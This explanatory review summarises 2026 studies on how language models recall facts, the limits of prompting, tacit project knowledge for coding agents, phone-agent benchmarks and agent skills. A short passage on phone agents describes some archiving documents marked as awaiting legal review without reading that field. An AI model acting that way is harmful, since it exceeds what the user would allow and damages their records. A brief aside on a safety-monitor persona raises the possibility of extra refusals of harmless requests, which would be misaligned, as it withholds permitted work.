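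In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra length mattered. Generating text evidently lets the model do more computation, even if the text is meaningless.

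The repeated "Let me think." replaced thinking that the model, which was trained to think, would have generated. Very long filler made the results worse. The filler also didn't do as well as real thinking, especially when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of many attempts was correct. So the result doesn't mean that a user should paste the phrase into a prompt hundreds of times.

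The other benefit came from recalling related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from its thinking, removed the one that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly. When given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

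An instruction to list relevant facts before answering might have a similar effect, and anyone could write this reminder prompt. But the experiment didn't test such an instruction, because it used facts that the model had already produced while thinking.

Recalling facts can also mislead the model if some of them are false. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the model's thinking was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but checking the facts required web searches, and a product that can search the web could look up the answer instead.

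### Rewording the question or assigning an expert role

Calderon and colleagues compared formal and everyday versions of the WikiProfile questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. Because they corrected strictly for running so many tests, they could have missed differences of a few percentage points. The tests also compared overall success rates, so rewording might still fix some answers and make others wrong. Neither style was reliably better, so the results give users who doubt an answer no general rule for rewording the question.

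Another common technique is a reminder prompt that assigns an expert persona, such as "You are an experienced historian." Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they report these results:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persona | 71.6% |
| Very short expert persona | 68.0% |
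| Long expert persona | 66.3% |

Personas were more useful when the task depended on style or behaviour. They improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from text. On one test, a safety monitor persona raised the share of attempted attacks the model refused from 53% to 71%, though this doesn't show whether the model also refused harmless requests more often.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly. MMLU is also multiple-choice, and WikiProfile found that picking an answer from a list is different from producing one. The results are a good reason not to expect a persona to improve recall, but they don't measure how much it would affect an open question about Oasis.

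Earlier studies of personas had mixed results. Hu and colleagues cite some that found benefits for reasoning and emotional support, and one that tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. In their own experiments, two models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning were an exception, doing better overall with a persona on a test of general chatbot tasks. But irrelevant personas helped about as much as relevant ones, so the expertise itself can't have been the main reason. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer prompt, which they think strengthened the models' reasoning.

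Switching on built-in thinking is therefore a better first step for getting a fact than rewording the question or telling the model it is an expert. If the fact is obscure or important, a web search is better still, because it can put the answer in the input instead of relying on the model to recall it.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a favourable source for testing whether models have stored an answer, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other material. Even the obscure facts in WikiProfile came from public encyclopedia pages.

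Some results suggest that missing knowledge becomes a bigger problem with harder questions. Ma and Hewitt's training raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on its trivia questions by 9.9 percentage points, but its score on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. If the model had stored most of the SimpleQA answers in an accessible form, better recall should have produced more of them. This evidence is indirect because nobody tested whether the model had encoded those facts.

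Specialist knowledge may be encoded far less often. For example, a repair procedure for a discontinued pump might appear only in one manual that no developer used for training. None of these studies measured how much such knowledge models store, although Calderon and colleagues designed their method for others to apply to specialist documents. Testing a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500.

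The encoding test also needs a passage that the model probably saw in training. If a company's internal manual was never in the training data, a model that correctly continues a passage from it must have guessed or worked out the rest.

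## Expert and project knowledge the model was never given

Some software projects depend on rules that nobody has written down. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that broke two such rules. The agent had to write one function for a program that searches documents and answers questions from the results. Its code ran without errors and looked complete, but it failed every test.

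The first rule was to put each passage into the same project-specific template as the questions. The program matches questions to documents by converting each question and each passage into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. Another part of the program puts every question into the template before converting it, so the passages need it too. The agent didn't apply the template to the passages, and the search still ran but gave worse results.

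The second rule was that the new function had to add its language model to a shared directory, where different parts of the program look up which model to use. The agent instead passed the model directly to the search component. This was enough for that component, but the other parts silently used a default model and produced wrong results.

The agent already had the source code of everything the correct function relied on, along with notes on that code. It never looked for either rule, and nothing in its reasoning suggested it had noticed anything was missing. In the earlier experiment with shortened bug reports, a simulated user had the missing details, but here a user new to the project might not have known the rules either.

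Jiang and colleagues call such rules *tacit knowledge*, which developers acquire by working on a project but don't document. They give it three properties:

- It stays hidden until someone tries to write the code and gets it wrong.
- It concerns the connections between components, so reading one component isn't enough.
- An agent that lacks it sees no sign of a gap, and so doesn't search or ask.

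However, unstated knowledge is sometimes available to the model. The agent could open every file in the project, including the code that applied the template to questions. An engineer who read both halves of the program could have worked out the rule. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) distinguishes *implicit* context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from *tacit* context, which is undocumented and which people often can't put into words. By that definition, the template rule looks implicit. A prompt might lead a model to infer an implicit rule, but only if the input or the weights contain some trace of it.

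### Practising on code that already works

Jiang and colleagues first tested an agent, OpenHands running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from specialised projects. It passed 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the correct answer relied on raised this by a fifth, to about 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about that code. Supplying these summaries as well brought a relative improvement of only 4.8%.

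Their own system, also called PRAXIS, makes the agent practise first:

1. It picks existing functions in the project, leaving out those in the test, and removes their contents.
2. The agent writes its own version of each function from a description.
3. A program runs the original and the new version on the same inputs and reports any differences.
4. The agent revises its version up to three times. If differences remain, it gets to see the original.
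5. The agent writes down what it got wrong as short lessons, and the system attaches each lesson to the relevant code and to related functions.
6. During later tasks, the lessons appear automatically whenever the agent opens that code.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 19.1% |
| Best competing method | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS | 32.1% |
| PRAXIS, with lessons from reading the code instead of practising | 27.5% |
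| PRAXIS, with a text search for lessons instead of automatic display | 28.2% |

Of the 131 tasks behind these percentages, OpenHands passed 25 and PRAXIS passed 42. Jiang and colleagues conclude that analysing source code directly can't recover tacit knowledge. But the version that only read the code passed 36 tasks, which accounts for 11 of the 17 extra passes and leaves six as the evidence that practice itself helps. Much of the useful knowledge was evidently in the code, but the agent needed something to extract it and present it at the right moment.

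The gain also depended on the model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus's rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%, a gain of two tasks. On a separate set of bugs in scientific software, the system raised DeepSeek's success rate from 27.2% to 31.2%.

General lessons were much less useful than specific ones. A competing method that collects experience from an agent's past work passed 7.8% of the KoCo-Bench tasks, fewer than OpenHands passed without help. Jiang and colleagues blame this partly on lessons too general to capture a project's own conventions. By contrast, two engineers checked 75 of PRAXIS's lessons. They classed about a third as business rules specific to the project and rated the sample 4.3 out of 5 on average for truthfulness.

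The study didn't test a plain reminder to consider the project's unwritten conventions. The instruction to explore and summarise came closest, and it helped little. PRAXIS didn't need anyone to write the rules down, but it needed working code to compare the agent's attempts against.

### Why rewording can't supply a missing fact

Suppose a new function has to follow three conventions: how the project writes dates, how it reports errors and how it names its log files. Each convention has four equally likely options, the three choices are unrelated, and nothing in the model's weights or input favours any option. The chance of getting all three right is

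¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Adding "Consider the project's conventions" to the prompt may lead the model to list all three conventions and discuss the options carefully, but its chance of choosing correctly is still 1 in 64. If it asks about the date format and gets an answer, the chance rises to 1 in 16. A second answer raises it to 1 in 4, and a third makes the correct choice certain.

The same argument works for any missing fact. Let A be the fact and G the model's answer. If A is independent of everything the model uses to produce G, then

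P(G = A) = Σₐ P(G = a) × P(A = a) ≤ maxₐ P(A = a).

The sum runs over the possible answers a. A prompt can change P(G = a), how often the model gives each answer, but not P(A = a), how often each answer is true. The sum is an average of the P(A = a) values, weighted by P(G = a), so it can't exceed the largest of them, and no prompt can do better than always giving the most likely answer.

If 70% of projects make the same choice for each of the three conventions, the best guess gets all three right 34% of the time (0.7³). Prompt wording can still bring a model that guesses poorly up to that level. For example, a model that tends to pick unusual options might improve a lot if the prompt told it to follow common practice. A reminder may also help when the guess is wrong, because it may lead the model to say that it guessed the date format, and the user can then correct it.

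There are several ways around the limit:

- **Hints.** Somebody who knows the convention states it in the prompt.
- **Documents.** The input includes a style guide, or existing code that follows the convention.
- **Tools.** The model can open files or search records. A reminder may then help indirectly, by getting the model to look.
- **Feedback.** If a test reports whether an attempt is right, the model can work through the 64 combinations. PRAXIS's practice stage relies on richer feedback of this kind.
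- **Regularities.** If projects that report errors in one way usually write dates in a particular way, the model can infer one convention from the other.

The first four add information to the input. With a regularity, the fact was never independent of what the model already had.

### The right prompt may exist, but somebody has to know it

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a related result for requests that carry too little information. In their example, a patient's pain has an exact severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports a whole number from 1 to 10. Everyone with a severity from 0.3 up to 0.4 gives the same number, so a model that sees only the number has to treat them all alike. Its best estimate is the midpoint. If severities are evenly spread, the average squared error that remains is

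Δ²/12,

where Δ is the width of each step, here 0.1. That makes a typical error of about 0.03. A larger or better-trained model can't reduce it, but a scale with 100 steps would cut the squared error to a hundredth.

More generally, if the possible tasks differ in more ways than the prompt can express, two different tasks will sometimes produce the same prompt. When no single answer suits both, some error is unavoidable. Mguni and colleagues also use the *data-processing inequality*, which states that processing a message can lose information about its source but can't add any. If a patient describes a rash badly, having the model rewrite the description won't recover the missing details, but a photograph might. Mguni and colleagues suggest supplying more information through images and external memory.

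Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ask which behaviours a prompt can bring out of a trained model. During training, a model sees text from many different sources or tasks and has to work out from the text so far what is likely to come next. In the ideal case, it learns to predict like this:

P(next | text so far) = Σ over tasks of P(next | task, text so far) × P(task | text so far)

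A prompt is part of the text the model predicts from, so it can make one task seem much more likely than the others, but it can't add a task that training didn't cover. In theory, a long enough prompt can make the model predict a single task from training almost perfectly, but there may be no such prompt if the target requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

They tested this on small networks trained to predict coin flips, where each sequence came from a coin with a random bias. The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a (h + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. A prompt of six flips with one head gives 25%, and one with no heads gives 12.5%. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts quite reached the best possible performance. A *soft prompt*, made of adjustable numbers instead of ordinary tokens, did reach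 it, but users can't type one into a chat window.

The second target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. No prompt worked perfectly, not even a soft one, but retraining the weights did. Flips in a prompt can move the network's estimate of the bias toward a particular value, but they can't limit it to two possible values. Training had covered both biases, so a prompt can fail to produce a combination even when the network has been trained on each part.

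In these terms, a model that has seen projects with each kind of date format can probably follow any of them, and "use day-month-year" would be enough. But the person writing the prompt has to know which of the four instructions to write. The researchers also needed outside information, since they tuned each soft prompt on about 256,000 sequences of flips from the target coin, and a general reminder includes no such data.

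The theory describes an ideal predictor, and Genewein and colleagues say that large commercial models will differ from it. They also note that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a model trained on so much text.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study ordinary text prompts for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that for some sets of questions, any transformer with fixed weights has at least one set of answers that no prompt of reasonable length can make it give. Counting the possible prompts gives some idea of why. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt can carry at most about 166 bits of information, so it can't specify 200 unrelated yes-or-no answers.

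They also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The result concerns the worst case, so everyday prompts aren't necessarily hard to improve.

### Facts the model could have looked up

Models often miss unstated requirements even when they can look up the information they need. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 everyday requests on a simulated iPhone. Each had a requirement that the user didn't state but that the agent could discover by checking the phone. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%, and the weakest model in 4.9%.

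In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. In stereo, each person would hear only half of the audio, so the agent should switch to mono. The phone's balance is also shifted to the right, and switching to mono pauses the podcast. GPT-5 read the audio settings, turned on mono, centred the balance and restarted playback. In the researchers' analysis of such cases across 11 models, 89% of agents turned on mono but only 11% also centred the balance.

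Other agents never checked. In one case, a user wanted captions for a lecture playing on an Apple TV, but most agents turned on captions on the phone. A single query would have shown where the lecture was playing. In another case, agents archived old documents without reading a field that marked some of them as awaiting legal review.

The agents could have looked up the facts, so the best-guess limit doesn't explain these failures. The system prompt even told them to think before acting, and that they would have to use actions such as "check_status" to learn about the phone. This general reminder to look wasn't enough, though we can't tell how much it helped because the study has no comparison without it. Extra thinking added about 1.5 percentage points at most.

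As with SaliTrap's impossible errands, these scores don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the researchers revised scenarios until a model failed. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. The complete pass confirms that an agent could find what it needed. But every scenario had a hidden requirement, so the test doesn't measure whether models take needless precautions.

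The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. In one scenario, they were supposed to turn the user's ocean sounds back on after a reading session. Only some users would want that, and asking would have shown whether this one did. The models tested are now several generations old, so current ones may do better.

PRAXIS avoids some of this problem by displaying a lesson as soon as the agent opens the relevant code, so the agent doesn't have to suspect that it's missing something. A phone assistant could similarly show the current audio output whenever an agent opens the caption settings.

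### Learning from what experts do

Experts can't always explain what they know, but their work may show it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used excerpts from real online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and was followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative. The researchers asked GPT-4o to "extract the thinking process of expert math teachers" and write it as guidance.

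GPT-4o wrote three versions of the guidance. For one, it used only what it had learned in training. For the other two, it also received 320 of the excerpts, and in one of these it had to produce exactly three steps. A fourth version was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

GPT-4o then used each set of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote replies, most after training with one of the sets. GPT-4o scored all the replies out of 10.

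| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, no excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with excerpts, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with excerpts, no set format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The excerpts helped in both experiments. The same model, with nearly the same instructions, wrote better guidance when it was given excerpts of what experts had done, and that guidance also beat the experts' own account. But more than half of the improvement in GPT-4o's replies was possible without any excerpts, by having the model write down the knowledge of teaching it already had and then follow it.

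Cho and colleagues also tested tips from other sources for correcting mistakes in any subject. Overall, these did about as well as the guidance based on excerpts. But the excerpt-based guidance scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which measured whether a reply helped pupils find and correct the mistake themselves. The general tips were at least as good at making replies sound caring, and one set was better.

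In another comparison, the researchers replaced the writing terms in tips for writing tutors with maths terms, so that "language problem" became "mathematical problem". The maths vocabulary improved the replies slightly, but without knowledge of maths teaching, they still scored 0.2 to 0.4 points below those based on the excerpts.

The quality of the replies also depended on the number of excerpts. With one to three, quality was unstable and no better than the experts' own. With many more, quality stabilized above the experts' level and then stopped improving. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned how experts make decisions and didn't merely copy their style. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model may also need several examples to copy a style well.

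Some of the guidance it extracted was also fairly simple. The best guidance told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices who received it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". This guidance made novices' replies sound significantly more caring than the framework from the interviews did, but not significantly more useful.

There is also reason for some caution about the scores. The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's unguided replies, so either GPT-4o was already close to expert level or the scoring favoured its way of writing. Eight experienced tutors agreed fairly well with the scores overall (rank correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54), and nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

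The advantage of the excerpts also shrank with newer models. In a repeat of the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance based on excerpts wasn't significantly better than guidance the models wrote without them. Maths teaching is widely documented, so most of what the excerpts contained may not have been new to these models. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from any guidance it wrote. Records of expert work therefore seem most valuable when they contain information that is new to the model and the model is capable enough to extract it.

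### Instructions that models write for themselves

Many coding agents can load *skills*, documents that explain how to do a particular kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares skills that people prepared with skills that agents wrote. For the agent-written skills, one agent read the task and wrote the skills without solving it, then a fresh agent attempted the task using them. In the three setups tested, the skills people prepared raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points compared with having no skills, while the agent-written skills lowered them by 8 to 12 points.

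The self-written skills looked like the prepared ones, but their content came from the task description and what the model already knew. Writing that down can still help when the subject is familiar. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that skills written by models often outperformed handcrafted ones on tasks from common professional roles, and that weaker models benefited more consistently than leading ones. Training data probably contains much advice about data science but none about a particular company's database.

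Supplying knowledge from outside doesn't always help either. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), agents with prepared skills that they couldn't revise did worse on average than agents with none. The paper suggests that such skills may fit the standard version of a task too closely and mislead the agent on later variations. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills based on another agent's separately checked solutions raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, though they added little when the agent already knew the procedure. In each comparison on a set of business tasks, agents with skills passed 73 to 94 tasks that they would otherwise have failed, but failed 14 to 32 that they would otherwise have passed.

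All these methods require someone to have recorded the knowledge, for example in working code, tutoring sessions or solved tasks. Shaw describes a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than the company expected, because experienced operators had been detecting trouble while walking around the plant, from a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. A model given all the control room's data would have no record of the smell, and the operators might not think to mention it.
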